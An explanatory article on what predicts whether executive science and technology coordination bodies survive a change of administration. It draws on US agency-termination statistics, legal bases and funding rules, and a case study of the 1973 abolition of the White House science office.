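# What predicts whether executive science and technology coordination bodies survive a change of administration

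## What are these bodies, and what counts as surviving?

Governments usually spread their science and technology work across several departments. In the United States, the departments of Defense, Energy, Commerce, and Health and Human Services all fund research, as do NASA and the National Science Foundation. Presidents and prime ministers therefore set up offices and councils to advise them and to keep the departments' work from conflicting. A coordination body is an office or council that aligns the work of several departments but runs few or no programmes itself. Some have lasted for decades, others closed when the leader who created them left office, and a few still exist in law but have not met for years. Law, money and politics all contribute to these differences, as does the definition of "surviving".

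Much of the evidence is about six American bodies. Most belong to the Executive Office of the President (EOP), the group of offices that serve the president directly.

- The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Congress established by statute in 1976, gives the president scientific and technical advice and helps to set the science agencies' budgets and priorities.
- The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) is a cabinet-level council, administered by OSTP, whose committees coordinate policy across the science agencies.
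- The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is a panel of mostly outside experts that successive presidents create afresh.
- The National Space Council is a cabinet-level group on space policy, with the vice president in the chair.
- The American Technology Council was a White House group for modernizing the government's own information technology.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which went by the name US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is a Commerce Department body that tests advanced AI models and develops methods for evaluating them.

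### Why leaders create them

Franklin Roosevelt's early coordinating bodies met a real need but proved too large to work well, a problem that has never fully gone away. He had given new Depression programmes to new agencies rather than existing departments, and somebody had to keep track of them. *The Executive Office of the President* (Relyea, 2008) describes how he set up an Executive Council in July 1933 with 24 members, including the whole cabinet. It met on Tuesday afternoons, had one professional staff assistant, and soon proved too cumbersome for real discussion. A smaller National Emergency Council followed that November. Roosevelt valued it as a place where people could "blow off", but thought it too became "too big to do much actual work". It last met in April 1936 but formally existed until a 1939 reorganization, when most of its functions moved to the new EOP.

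Some observers think these councils taught Roosevelt that a stronger staff of his own would provide better coordination than a committee of department heads. Later presidents have used both designs, often side by side. For example, OSTP is a staff office and the NSTC is a committee of department heads.

*Executive Branch Reorganization* (2017), a report by Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, says that leaders turn to coordination groups when agencies have shared missions or overlapping jurisdictions. A group can ease the resulting problems without the upheaval of merging departments. But a group without its own budget may have little power over its members, and agencies may see it as another layer of bureaucracy. Some groups also outlast the need for them.

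According to Relyea, whether an EOP unit lasts depends largely on its "usefulness to the President", as a manager, a symbol or a place to put political allies. That is plausible but hard to test, since the best evidence that a president found an office useful is that the president kept it. A better explanation has to use something observable before the decision, such as the kind of work the body does or its legal basis.

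### Advising, coordinating and operating

An advisory body gives its opinion to an official, who is free to ignore it. A coordinating body gets departments to align their plans and budgets, while the departments keep their legal powers. An operating body acts for the government by awarding grants, running laboratories or deciding cases. PCAST advises, the NSTC coordinates, and OSTP does some of both. CAISI doesn't fit easily with these three because it tests models, which is operating work.

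American law distinguishes only between bodies that purely advise and bodies that do anything more. GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2008), a manual on public spending by Congress's auditors, gives the Justice Department's test from 1979. Advisers become an agency if the official they report to gives them "actual authority to take substantive action" on the government's behalf, but not merely by meeting and advising as a group. A little operating work is enough to make a body more than advisory. In 1982 the department concluded that a council under the United States Information Agency that gave advice but also solicited contributions was not purely advisory. The distinction determines which bodies must go to Congress for money.

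### Who can create a body, and who can end it

A US body can rest on a statute, on an executive order or on the decision of a department head.

| Legal basis | Who creates the body | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress | Congress, by another act |
| Executive order | The president | Any later president, by a new order; Congress, by an act |
| Department head's decision | The secretary of the department | That secretary or a later one; the president, by directing the secretary; Congress, by an act |

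A body created by statute has the strongest legal protection. In 1973 Richard Nixon requested no further funding for the Office of Economic Opportunity, an anti-poverty agency that Congress had created within the Executive Office of the President, and the agency's head told grant recipients to start winding down. A federal court blocked the shutdown. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025), the court held that the president had no authority to end the programmes early or close the office without new legislation. The same report describes the case law on this point as limited, so the protection rests on few precedents. The protection was also weaker for much of the twentieth century, when presidents could abolish statutory bodies through reorganization plans, a power that lapsed in 1984.

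A statute can also contain a sunset clause, which ends a body on a set date unless Congress renews it. Nixon created the Council on International Economic Policy by memorandum in 1971, and Congress codified it the following year, writing into statute a body that had rested on executive action. The council still ceased operations on 30 September 1977, when its authorization ran out. OSTP is the better-known example of codification. The 1976 act gave permanent form to an advisory function that had until then existed "at each President's discretion", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2019).

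An executive order is a written presidential directive to the executive branch. A president can issue one without Congress, and a successor can cancel it just as quickly. Ed Gillespie, an adviser to George W. Bush, said of one order issued late in Bush's presidency that future presidents would have to "repeal or live with" it. A council created by executive order can therefore last a long time because no one bothers to repeal the order.

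The least visible basis is a department head's decision. A general "housekeeping" law lets secretaries regulate the business of their departments, and together with their power to delegate tasks it lets them set up offices that no statute mentions. The Interior Department's Minerals Management Service shows that such an office can gain recognition from Congress and still be broken up by its department. The secretary created the service in 1982. Congress funded it for 1983 and named its director to a council on ocean research in 1996, but neither step codified the service. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the department split it into three parts under the same authority it had used to create it.

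The Congressional Research Service wrote in its 2017 report only that a coordinating mechanism set by statute could "arguably" be more durable across administrations. This caution is reasonable, because a statute can settle who may end a body but cannot make a president listen to the body.

### Money and staff

A body can exist legally without having money to pay its staff. As early as 1843, an attorney general recognized that Congress could put presidential commissions in this position by refusing appropriations, and so "paralyze a function which it is not competent to destroy".

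The modern rule dates from 1944, when Congress had grown wary of the agencies that Roosevelt was creating by executive order. Under the Russell Amendment, an agency more than a year old may not spend money without a specific appropriation or authorization from Congress. A president cannot avoid this limit by renaming an agency created by executive order, because the law counts a new agency with substantially the same duties as having begun when the earlier one did. Two exceptions matter for science councils. The Justice Department reads the rule as not covering purely advisory bodies, and a 1945 law lets departments pay out of their own budgets for an interagency group on which they are represented.

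A president can keep a panel of advisers or a council of departments going for years without asking Congress for a budget line. But the council then has no money of its own, and departments that lose interest can stop contributing.

OSTP's appropriation understates what the office can do. The money comes as a single account with an authorized number of full-time posts, according to the House Science Committee (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* describes how OSTP has also long relied on fellows and on staff borrowed from other agencies and from outside government. Borrowed staff let an office grow quickly, but they can also leave quickly, without a vote in Congress.

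The executive branch can also empty an office without abolishing it. George W. Bush created the Office of Homeland Security by executive order in October 2001. Two years later, House appropriators noticed that the administration had relabelled the office's account as the Homeland Security Council's, apparently moving 66 staff with it. Congress then funded the council but not the office. Relyea lists the office as dormant, meaning that a body still exists in law but has no members, staff or meetings.

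### Five measures of survival

Studies of how long government bodies last define termination differently. *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) reviewed twelve articles and found that their definitions differed too much to pool the results. Researchers who study political control tend to count any substantial change that politicians impose, sometimes even a new name, while those more interested in the institution itself count only outright disbandment. Termination rates therefore mean little without the definitions behind them. Greasley and Hanretty, who counted renamings and reorganizations as endings, found that 58% of their sample had ended within 23 years. James and colleagues did not count name changes, yet they recorded 109 endings among 153 bodies, or 71%, over a period of the same length. The looser definition would be expected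 to give the higher rate, but it gave the lower one, presumably because the samples and other criteria also differed.

It is safer to measure legal existence, activity, name, function and capacity separately, because a body can keep some and lose others. Suppose a president creates a National Battery Council by executive order. Five departments send members, a director and six borrowed staff run it, and it produces a joint plan for battery research every year. Then a president of the other party takes office. She might leave the order in force but appoint no director, while the staff return to their departments, the meetings stop and an official at OSTP takes over the joint plan. Or she might revoke the order and sign a new one creating an Energy Storage Task Force with the same director, staff, meetings and plan.

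| Measure | Question to ask | Council left idle | Council replaced by task force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal existence | Is the original statute, order or decision still in force? | Yes | No |
| Activity | Does the body still meet and produce work? | No | Yes |
| Name | Does it have the same name? | Yes | No |
| Function | Does somebody still do its job? | Yes, at OSTP | Yes |
| Capacity | Does it have staff and a budget? | No | Yes |

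The idle council would count as surviving, and the replaced one would not, if we went by names and legal texts, even though only the replacement has anyone working in it.

In real cases, a body's name, legal status and work do not always change together. Between April 1973 and June 1974, Nixon's energy staff passed from a National Energy Office to an Energy Policy Office, then to a Federal Energy Office, and finally into a Federal Energy Administration. Counted by name, three bodies ended in fourteen months under one president, though the work never stopped. PCAST existed legally before it was active. Donald Trump established the present council by executive order in January 2025, but the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) dates its first appointed members to 25 March 2026.

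Activity is the hardest of the five to judge from outside. The political scientist Julia Gray, who studies international organizations, proposes counting meetings and outputs and comparing each body with its own past rather than with a common standard (Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*). By that measure, a council that has always met twice a year is not in decline just because another meets monthly. *Life, Death, or Zombie* (Gray (2018)) sorted international economic organizations since 1950 and found that about 52% were alive and functioning, 10% were essentially dead, and 38% were "zombies" that endured without staying truly active. The survival rate is therefore about 90% if zombies count as survivors and about 52% if they don't. The share of zombies among White House councils could be quite different, because sovereign states set up international organizations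 together and no single leader can close one with a signature.

Gray also warns against treating dormancy as failure. An idle body can preserve legal authority and institutional memory at little cost, and a later leader can revive it. The five measures also don't show whether a body did its job well. A busy council can be useless, and closing one that has finished its task may be good management.

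### A change of party is the harder test

Leaders also change without a change of party, when a president dies or resigns, when a party wins again with a new candidate, or when a governing party replaces its prime minister. Even these changes can end a coordination body. Gerald Ford succeeded Nixon, a fellow Republican, in August 1974, and by the end of September a new Economic Policy Board had taken over the functions of Nixon's Council on Economic Policy.

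A change of party adds a reason to object to a body's function itself. The new president has usually campaigned against the old one's policies, brings in different advisers and wants to show an early break. Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) notes that incoming and outgoing presidents both rely on executive orders around a handover, and suggests that the incentive may be especially strong when they come from different parties. In its example, George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors in 1992 to tell employees that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton cancelled the order in February 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton's decision in February 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush's in January 2009, each within weeks of taking office. The example probably overstates the danger to a science council, because labour law divides the American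 parties far more sharply than scientific advice does, but it shows how quickly a president from a new party can cancel an unwelcome order.

The relevant event is therefore political turnover, the replacement of the party that controlled the executive or the legislature when a body was created. A body that has outlasted three leaders of one party may never have faced a president with a motive to close it. It is difficult to compare handovers within a party to handovers between parties using recent American cases, because every handover of the presidency since 1989 has also changed the party in power. Evidence on handovers within a party has to come from older American cases or from parliamentary countries, where a governing party can change its leader between elections.

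## What do statistics on US government bodies show?

More than half of the US government agencies created after the Second World War had ended by 1997. Agencies without a statute were more likely to end, as were those facing a president from a different party than their creator's. It is much less clear how much the statutes themselves protected the agencies that had them. The first large count, Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), looked at the agencies inside US executive departments in 1923 and 1973, and found that only 27 of 421 had ended. This seemed to support what political scientists believed for much of the twentieth century, that governments almost never close an agency and that an agency becomes safer the longer it lasts.

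### Why Kaufman found so few endings

Kaufman found that 27 of the agencies alive in 1923, about 15%, had ended by 1973. Those 27 are only about 6% of all 421 agencies he counted, but that total includes every agency he found alive in 1973, none of which could have ended by then.

Even 15% is too low an estimate of the closure rate for newly created bodies, because Kaufman's sample includes only agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973. It omits agencies that opened and closed between those years, such as Roosevelt's National Emergency Council. The agencies from 1923 had already survived their early years, and contemporaries that closed before 1923 are also missing.

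*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) describes how the political scientist Daniel Carpenter reanalyzed part of Kaufman's data in 2000. Carpenter estimated the hazard rate, which is the chance that a body ends in a given period if it has lasted until then. Suppose that 100 offices open on the same day, 10 close in the first year and 9 close in the second. The number of closures falls, but the hazard rate is 10% in both years, because only 90 offices were left to close in the second. Carpenter also corrected for censoring, which occurs when some agencies are still open at the end of the data, so their full lifespans are unknown. With these corrections, the hazard rate did not simply fall with age, as the old belief implied it would.

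### Counting from birth

Lewis avoided Kaufman's sampling problem by tracking agencies from their creation rather than starting with ones already established. Using the government's official directory, the *United States Government Manual*, he found 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the last day of 1997, 251 of them had ended, which is 59%, although the article prints 62%.

Lewis counted an agency as ended if the government eliminated it along with its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. A new name or a move to another department was not enough by itself. The Interstate Commerce Commission counted as ended when Congress abolished it in 1995, even though a new Surface Transportation Board took over its remaining work. Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, a summary of the article, mentions Nixon's Council on Economic Policy when discussing such cases.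 The 59% therefore measures how often organizations disappeared, not how often the government stopped doing their work.

One of the agencies that ended was the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. Its statute gave it little protection after Republicans won both houses, and they closed it soon afterwards, in 1995. They presented the closure as a saving, but according to *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004), many of them also resented the office's expansion into areas such as health care, which the Democratic majority had overlooked.

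### How the hazard model works

Lewis then asked which conditions went with a higher or lower hazard rate. His main model covers 6,477 agency-years, one for each calendar year of each agency's life, so the 251 endings work out at about 3.9% a year. He used a Cox proportional hazards model, which has this form:

hazard at age t = baseline hazard at age t × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The baseline is the risk that comes with an agency's age, and the method needs no assumption about how that risk changes as the agency gets older. Each x is a fact about the agency or the year, such as whether Congress created the agency by statute (1 if it did, 0 if not). Each b is the coefficient the model estimates for that fact. Changing x from 0 to 1 multiplies the hazard rate by exp(b), so a positive coefficient means more risk and a negative one means less.

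| Condition | Coefficient | Hazard multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Congress created the agency by statute | −0.73 | 0.48 |
| President is from a different party than at creation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| One party holds the presidency and Congress (unified government) | 0.67 | 1.95 |
| House majority is from a different party than at creation | 0.26 | 1.30 |
| New administration | 0.22 | 1.25 |
| Country is at war | 0.96 | 2.61 |
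| Agency was meant to be temporary | 1.30 | 3.67 |
| Agency has its own line in the budget | −0.14 | 0.87 |

Statutory agencies faced about half the hazard of termination of agencies that rested on executive action. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 0.37 to 0.63, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The hazard was about two-thirds higher under an "unfriendly" president, meaning one from a different party than the president in office when the agency began, with a range of roughly 1.2 to 2.3 times. Once the model accounted for party, a new administration had a smaller and less certain effect. This fits the view that a change of party puts agencies at more risk than a change of leader. Having a separate budget line, Lewis's measure of size, made no clear difference.

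To see how these effects combine, take the imaginary National Battery Council again, which rests on an executive order. A president from the other party takes office, and that party also controls Congress. Compare the council with a statutory battery office that has a president from its creator's party and a Congress controlled by the opposition. The council's disadvantages sum to 0.73 + 0.52 + 0.67 = 1.92, and exp(1.92) is about 6.8, so the council faces 6.8 times the hazard. (This leaves aside any change in the House majority since each body began.)

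If the office had a 2% chance of closing each year, the council's chance would be about 13.6%. Over a four-year term, the office would have a 92% chance of surviving and the council 56%. The 2% is an assumption, but the example shows that a body can face a much higher risk of closing than another and still be more likely than not to outlast a single hostile president.

The 6.8 multiplier may overstate the danger to a council created by executive order. Lewis explains the effect of unified government by arguing that an agency's defenders are more likely to control a branch when government is divided. That matters for a statutory agency, because Congress has to agree to close it. But a president can revoke an executive order whichever party controls Congress, and the model applies the same multiplier to both kinds of agency.

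The model also assumes that an unfriendly president raises the hazard by the same proportion for statutory and executive-created agencies, and none of Lewis's published tables includes a term to test this. Statutory agencies lasted longer on average, but these estimates therefore can't show whether a statute helps most when the other party takes the White House, which is when supporters of codification expect it to matter.

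### How much does complete turnover matter?

Lewis ran a second version of the model to examine complete turnover, in which a different party has taken both the House and the White House and governs with a unified Congress. He reports that this raised the hazard by 236%. He appears to have added separate increases of about 51%, 75% and 112%, based on the printed coefficients. But effects in a Cox model should be multiplied. Multiplying all the relevant terms, including a small negative one for the House majority, gives a hazard about 4.9 times its usual level, an increase of roughly 385%.

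I would not put much weight on the exact size of this effect.

Between 1946 and 1997, Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress only in 1953 and 1954. The estimate therefore depends on agencies that began under Democratic control before Eisenhower took office, and on agencies that began in his first two years and later faced unified Democratic governments. That is a narrow basis for predicting what happens at other changes of administration.

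Lewis repeated the analysis using estimates of how liberal or conservative politicians were instead of their party labels. A large ideological shift in the White House went with a 46% higher hazard of termination, while the shift in the House of Representatives was associated with a difference of only about 4%. But when the model included interactions, change in one branch mattered only if the other had changed too.

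### Can Congress add further protection?

Besides creating an agency by statute, Congress can put it partly beyond the president's control. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, tested whether this makes agencies last, using nearly the same data (250 endings among 423 agencies). He looked at statutory creation as well as fixed terms for agency heads, rules requiring members from both parties, exemption from normal review by the president's budget office, and exclusion from presidents' reorganization plans.

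All of these protections were associated with longer lives. An agency exempt from normal budget review had close to a 60% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 20% for others. The chance was about 35% with fixed terms and 25% without them. Exclusion from reorganization plans had the largest estimated effect, but Lewis advised caution about its size because only one excluded agency ended, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. The advantage of a statute was slightly smaller than in his earlier article, with a coefficient of −0.61 rather than −0.73. Agencies run by a board or commission faced about twice the hazard of termination of those with a single head, after he accounted for the other protections.

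Lewis argues that insulated agencies follow policies closer to what members in the middle of Congress want, which gives Congress less reason to close them. He assumed this because no measure of policy existed across so many agencies. As indirect support, he pointed out that agencies with fixed terms and party balance lasted longer, even though those features do little to make closure harder.

These protections are a poor fit for a White House science office. A president wants advisers who share the administration's aims and will speak frankly in private. A director whom the president cannot remove might keep the job but lose access, and the president could ask somebody else for advice. Insulation helps a regulator because the regulator can keep issuing rules without the president's support, but an office that coordinates departments on the president's behalf can do little without that support.

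*Agencies by Presidential Design* (2002), by William Howell and Lewis, studies the agencies that presidents create alone, without a statute. Citing that work, Lewis notes that more than 40% of agencies created since 1946 were created by executive action, and that the growing number of such agencies has made the executive branch easier for presidents to reorganize.

### When are bodies most at risk?

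Carpenter and Lewis theorized that leaders wait for evidence before closing an agency because closure is costly and hard to reverse. Serious failures are rare, so it takes time to learn whether an agency is unreliable or has just been unlucky. If they are right, few agencies should be closed immediately. The risk of an agency being closed should rise as evidence builds up, then fall because most of the remaining agencies are sound.

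They tested this on 398 of the agencies in Lewis's data, leaving out those meant to be temporary. Of these, 227 had ended. The hazard did rise and then fall, but the timing of the peak is uncertain. The peak came at about five years in the raw data and between five and twelve years in the fitted curves. In a year-by-year estimate, the second year was not distinguishable from the fifth. The abstract gives five years, while the conclusion gives twelve as the best estimate.

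An early peak in the risk of termination would mean that a new body is most at risk around its first change of president. The peak may occur because the coalition behind an agency usually takes a few years to lose power. But the pattern remained after Carpenter and Lewis accounted for changes in which party held the presidency and the House, so political turnover does not seem to explain all of it.

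Their results also separate the different kinds of executive action, which Lewis's first article combined. Compared with agencies created by executive order:

| Legal origin | Coefficient | Hazard relative to executive order |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | −1.04 | 0.35 |
| Reorganization plan | −0.85 | 0.43 |
| Departmental order | −0.38 | 0.68 |

Agencies created by executive order had the highest hazard, nearly three times that of statutory ones. Repeating the battery council comparison with these figures gives a ratio of about 7.5 instead of 6.8, but the data are largely the same, so this provides little independent confirmation.

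Agencies created by departmental order survived better than those created by executive order, which is more surprising because a secretary can close them just as easily. Perhaps an office inside a department attracts less attention, or a new president is less likely to see it as a predecessor's project. Carpenter and Lewis did not test either idea, and the difference is only borderline significant. Executive-order agencies account for only about 9% of the agency-years, so the comparison rests on a fairly small group.

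Agencies were less likely to be closed when the federal deficit was large, contrary to what many people expect. An improvement of about $100 billion in the federal balance, in 1995 dollars, was associated with a roughly 50% higher hazard of closure. Carpenter and Lewis argue that this is because closing an agency costs money at first, through severance, relocation and payments to win over opponents. The result weakened when they accounted for the number of new agencies created each year, and in the Cox model it was no longer significant. The deficit probably matters little for a council with a handful of borrowed staff, because closing it costs almost nothing.

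### A smaller study finds no effect of statutes

*Do Adaptation and Selection Affect the Survival of Public Organizations?*, a later study by Kuipers, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues, followed 142 agencies, all of which the government's directory had listed as independent. By 2011, 74 of them had ended. Agencies with small budgets or sunset clauses faced a higher risk of ending. Whether an agency began by statute or by executive action made no significant difference.

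This challenges Lewis's result, but it may not apply to White House councils. The team left out bureaus inside cabinet departments because their dependence on "the whims of executives" was itself an explanation for survival. A statute is supposed to reduce that dependence, so it could easily matter less among agencies that already have some independence. The sample is also about a third the size of Lewis's, which makes a moderate effect harder to detect.

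The two studies also disagree about what counts as an ending. When Congress moved the National Archives into a new agency in 1949, Lewis recorded the National Archives and Records Service as a new body. Kuipers and colleagues treated it as the same organization because it had the same leader, building and staff. They argue that Lewis's rules count too many agencies as created or ended. If agencies created by the executive go through more of these reorganizations than those created by statute, his rules would also exaggerate how much a statute helps an agency survive.

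Kuipers and colleagues also cast doubt on the importance of unfriendly presidents, finding that about 60% of the agencies that ended did so under a president from the same party as their creator. This share alone doesn't show that a change of party is harmless, because every agency begins under a friendly president and many of these agencies date from the twenty consecutive years when Roosevelt and Truman were president. If agencies spent 75% of their years under friendly presidents but only 60% of endings happened in those years, the yearly risk of ending would still be twice as high under unfriendly presidents. A better test compares endings per year under each kind of president, as Lewis's model does.

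Another result from the same 142 agencies changed between versions. The working paper found that rewriting an agency's mission had no significant effect on its survival. The published version, *Does organizational adaptation really matter?* (Boin, Kofman and colleagues, 2017), concluded that proactive adaptation increased the risk of termination. This evidence is too weak a basis for advising a science office either to broaden its mission or to leave it alone.

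In *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen examined an older group of agencies, the New Deal bodies from Roosevelt's first term. More than half were gone within twelve years. The study found that the effects of design on how long the bodies lasted changed over time. According to Kuipers and colleagues, its findings on statutes matched Lewis's, but it found no clear link between sunset clauses and survival.

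### Which bodies are missing from the data?

Lewis excluded purely advisory bodies, which would rule out PCAST. His data include some White House coordination bodies, but he did not estimate their hazard separately. Kuipers and colleagues excluded councils made up only of officials who sit because of their other jobs, a description that fits the NSTC. The bodies of most interest here are therefore either absent or a small part of a group that also contains regulators, government corporations and whole departments.

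This could bias the results in either direction. A panel of outside advisers is cheap to keep and easy to ignore, so a new president may not bother to close it. But it has few employees or beneficiaries who would object if it were closed. We can't tell from the statistics which matters more.

Carpenter and Lewis also left out dormancy. They counted only legal endings, arguing that governments rarely kill an agency by cutting its budget and, when they do, often close it formally afterwards. That is reasonable for a regulator with hundreds of staff but less convincing for a council with no budget of its own. The idle version of the National Battery Council, for example, would count as a survivor in every year of the data.

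Some endings were also successes for an agency's supporters. Lewis gives the example of the Drug Enforcement Administration, which replaced four separate narcotics agencies. People who wanted stronger enforcement lost those agencies but got a more powerful one. A science council replaced by a better-funded office would look like a failure in the same way.

### Does the statute do the protecting?

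The statute effect is hard to interpret mainly because Congress does not choose at random which bodies to establish by statute. A bill needs support from committees, majorities in both houses and usually the president. A body that can attract such support may have been likely to last anyway, in which case part of the statute effect would reflect that support rather than the statute itself.

If Congress tends to pass statutes for bodies that already have broad support, this selection could produce an effect as large as the one Lewis found, even if statutes did nothing to help bodies survive. Suppose that, of 100 new bodies, 50 have broad support and a 2% chance of ending each year, and 50 have little support and a 6% chance. If Congress passes statutes for 40 of the first group and 10 of the second, the bodies with statutes have an average 2.8% chance of ending in the first year, compared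 with 5.2% for those without.

| | Popular bodies (2% hazard) | Unpopular bodies (6% hazard) | Average hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a statute | 40 | 10 | 2.8% |
| Without a statute | 10 | 40 | 5.2% |

The statutory bodies have 0.54 times the hazard of the others, the same ratio Lewis estimated in 2004. But in this example, giving an unpopular body a statute would not change its chances of survival.

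Lewis tried to deal with this problem in his 2004 models by accounting for whether an agency regulates, judges cases or sells services, whether government was divided when it began, and whether it had its own budget line. Agencies created by statute still had an advantage. He acknowledged that the ideal measure would be an agency's support from the people it serves, which he did not have. Accounting for the type of work doesn't fill this gap, because two agencies that do the same kind of work can have very different numbers of supporters in Congress.

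Selection can also bias the estimates the other way, making them understate how much a statute helps. Lewis argues that Congress is keenest to protect an agency when it expects present or future presidents to oppose the agency's work, so some statutes would go to the bodies with the most determined opponents. I think the first bias is likely to be larger for science offices, because they seldom provoke the kind of fight that makes Congress shield an agency from the president.

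Statutes probably do have some effect of their own. Nixon clearly wanted to close the Office of Economic Opportunity, but a court ruling based on the agency's statute stopped him. It is uncertain how much of the halved hazard comes from legal obstacles like this one. Lewis found that the estimated effect shrank but stayed significant when he assumed that agencies still operating in 1997 would last another ten to a hundred years.

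These studies also don't directly measure codification, because they record how an agency began, not whether Congress later gave it a statute. They would presumably count Nixon's Council on International Economic Policy as an executive creation for its whole existence, even though it was later codified. A better test would follow the same bodies before and after codification, and compare them with similar bodies whose bills narrowly failed. The White House science office allows at least the before-and-after comparison, since it existed under weaker legal arrangements before Congress passed the 1976 act.

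## Why did the White House science office fall in 1973 and last after 1976?

John F. Kennedy set up the first White House science office, the Office of Science and Technology (OST), in 1962, and Richard Nixon abolished it in 1973. OSTP replaced it in 1976 and has since survived eight changes of party in the White House. The two offices did much the same job, so comparing them comes close to the before-and-after test of codification that the statistics lack. The test is imperfect because the politics changed along with the law. OST also survived a change of administration, from Lyndon Johnson to Nixon in 1969, and Nixon abolished it only after his own re-election.

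### From a committee to an office

In 1957, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, Dwight Eisenhower appointed a special assistant for science and technology. He also brought an existing panel of outside scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). The special assistant chaired PSAC and, from 1959, a council of officials from the science agencies. None of these arrangements had a basis in statute, but Kennedy kept them all when the presidency changed party in 1961.

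The special assistant's staff soon became one of the largest in the White House. Stever (2002), a later science adviser, recalls in his memoir *In War and Peace* that Kennedy's adviser, Jerome Wiesner, needed still more people and that only Congress could pay for them. Members of Congress also wanted someone they could question about science policy, according to the historian Zuoyue Wang's *Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2014). OST met both needs because it had its own appropriation and a Senate-confirmed director who could testify. The director also remained the president's confidential adviser, and in that role did not have to answer to Congress.

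The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, had been responsible for evaluating the government's science programmes since 1950. Kennedy (1962), in *Special Message to the Congress Transmitting Reorganization Plan 2 of 1962*, explained that NSF could not do this well because it stood at the same level as the agencies it was supposed to coordinate, so the work had to move up to the president's own offices. Nixon moved the work back to NSF in 1973.

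### Why did Nixon close it?

Nixon eliminated PSAC first. At its last meeting, in the fall of 1972, the members had planned to discuss how to improve their relations with him. When Stever, then the director of NSF, arrived late, they were already walking out, and the physicist Luis Alvarez told him, "We've been fired." Nixon needed no legislation to do this. According to the Congressional Research Service, he accepted the members' pro forma resignations and appointed nobody new. On 12 January 1973 George Shultz, the treasury secretary, told Stever that OST would also close and that NSF would take over many of its functions. The plan went to Congress two weeks later and took effect on 1 July.

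The usual explanation is that scientists had opposed Nixon in public. When he asked for money for an antiballistic missile system in 1969, several former science advisers and past PSAC members testified against it. Some had also opposed his plans for a supersonic airliner. They spoke as private citizens, but many had advised presidents in confidence. Wang also cites disputes over the Vietnam War, and writes that Nixon had come to believe the advisory system served scientists more than it served him.

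Stever accepts that the missile dispute mattered but calls it "simplistic" as a full explanation. The gap of more than three years between the hearings and the closure supports his view. His memoir is also the best evidence that the resentment existed. When he told Shultz and the budget director, Roy Ash, that the White House still needed something like PSAC, they said it was "not in the cards".

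Nixon's official reason for closing OST was instead to sharply reduce the size of the Executive Office, as he told Congress in the message that accompanies the U.S. Code's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1973* (1973). The same plan closed the space council, as well as the Office of Emergency Preparedness, which had nothing to do with scientists' dissent. Nixon estimated that closing OST and the space council would save more than $2 million a year. He said that NSF had "matured" enough to coordinate other agencies, but he did not answer Kennedy's objection that NSF was only their equal.

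Stever also says the office had been losing its purpose for a decade. Under Eisenhower, the science adviser and PSAC were almost the only people in the White House working on national security technology. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, then built up a staff that took over much of this work. The science office took on food, the environment and later energy, where the answers were less clear and the politics more difficult. Other White House offices also claimed parts of those subjects. Johnson's White House lost confidence in the science advisers during the Vietnam War. Nixon made it known that he relied on the Defense Department for technical judgments about missile defence.

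None of these accounts explains everything. An economy drive doesn't explain why the White House refused even a part-time panel of outsiders, or why PSAC ended months before Nixon announced the wider reductions. Revenge doesn't explain why the emergency office closed too, or why Nixon kept the title of science adviser and gave it to Stever. The most likely reading is that the quarrel ended PSAC, the reorganization gave Nixon an opportunity to close OST, and years of little use left few people in the White House with a reason to object. This remains a judgment, because Nixon's message was a public justification, and Stever wrote his memoir almost thirty years later and his own agency had gained from the change.

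Stever continued a weaker version of the job from a new policy office inside NSF, but few of OST's staff would join him, partly because they saw the move as a step down. Outside scientists complained that the adviser now had to go through Shultz to reach the president. In July 1973 the administration responded by promising Stever direct access to Nixon and a role in classified work. On the five measures of survival, OST lost its legal existence, name and staff, but some of its function survived elsewhere.

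### How could a president close an office by plan?

Kennedy created OST through a reorganization plan, and Nixon abolished it the same way. Congress first gave presidents this power in 1932, for limited periods, and had to keep renewing it. Nixon asked for a renewal ten days after taking office, in *Special Message to the Congress Requesting New Authority* (1969).

Under the rules in force from 1949, a reorganization plan that the president sent to Congress became law unless either chamber rejected it by a simple vote within about 60 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority* (2025) notes that this put the burden of action on a plan's opponents. From 1971 each plan also had to cover one "logically consistent subject matter", which is presumably why Nixon's message described closing a science office, a space council and an emergency office as a single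 exercise in streamlining.

Democrats controlled both chambers in 1973 and could have saved the office by voting down the plan in either one. According to the House Committee on Science and Astronautics' *Federal Policy, Plans and Organization for Science and Technology* (1974), the two Government Operations committees reviewed the plan briefly and Congress did nothing more, which amounted to approval. Stever was close to shock. After he testified, one congressman remarked, "I guess the president can organize his White House any way he wants." OST also had few likely defenders left in Congress. Nearly all the special committees on science that members had formed in the 1960s were gone, and federal research spending had fallen from 12.6% of the budget to 6.5% in under a decade.

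A statute would not have saved OST, because a reorganization plan could abolish statutory agencies too. The plan that abolished OST also abolished the space council, which Congress had created by statute in 1958. In Carpenter and Lewis's data, agencies created by reorganization plan survived almost as well as statutory ones, so OST's origin did not make it unusually vulnerable.

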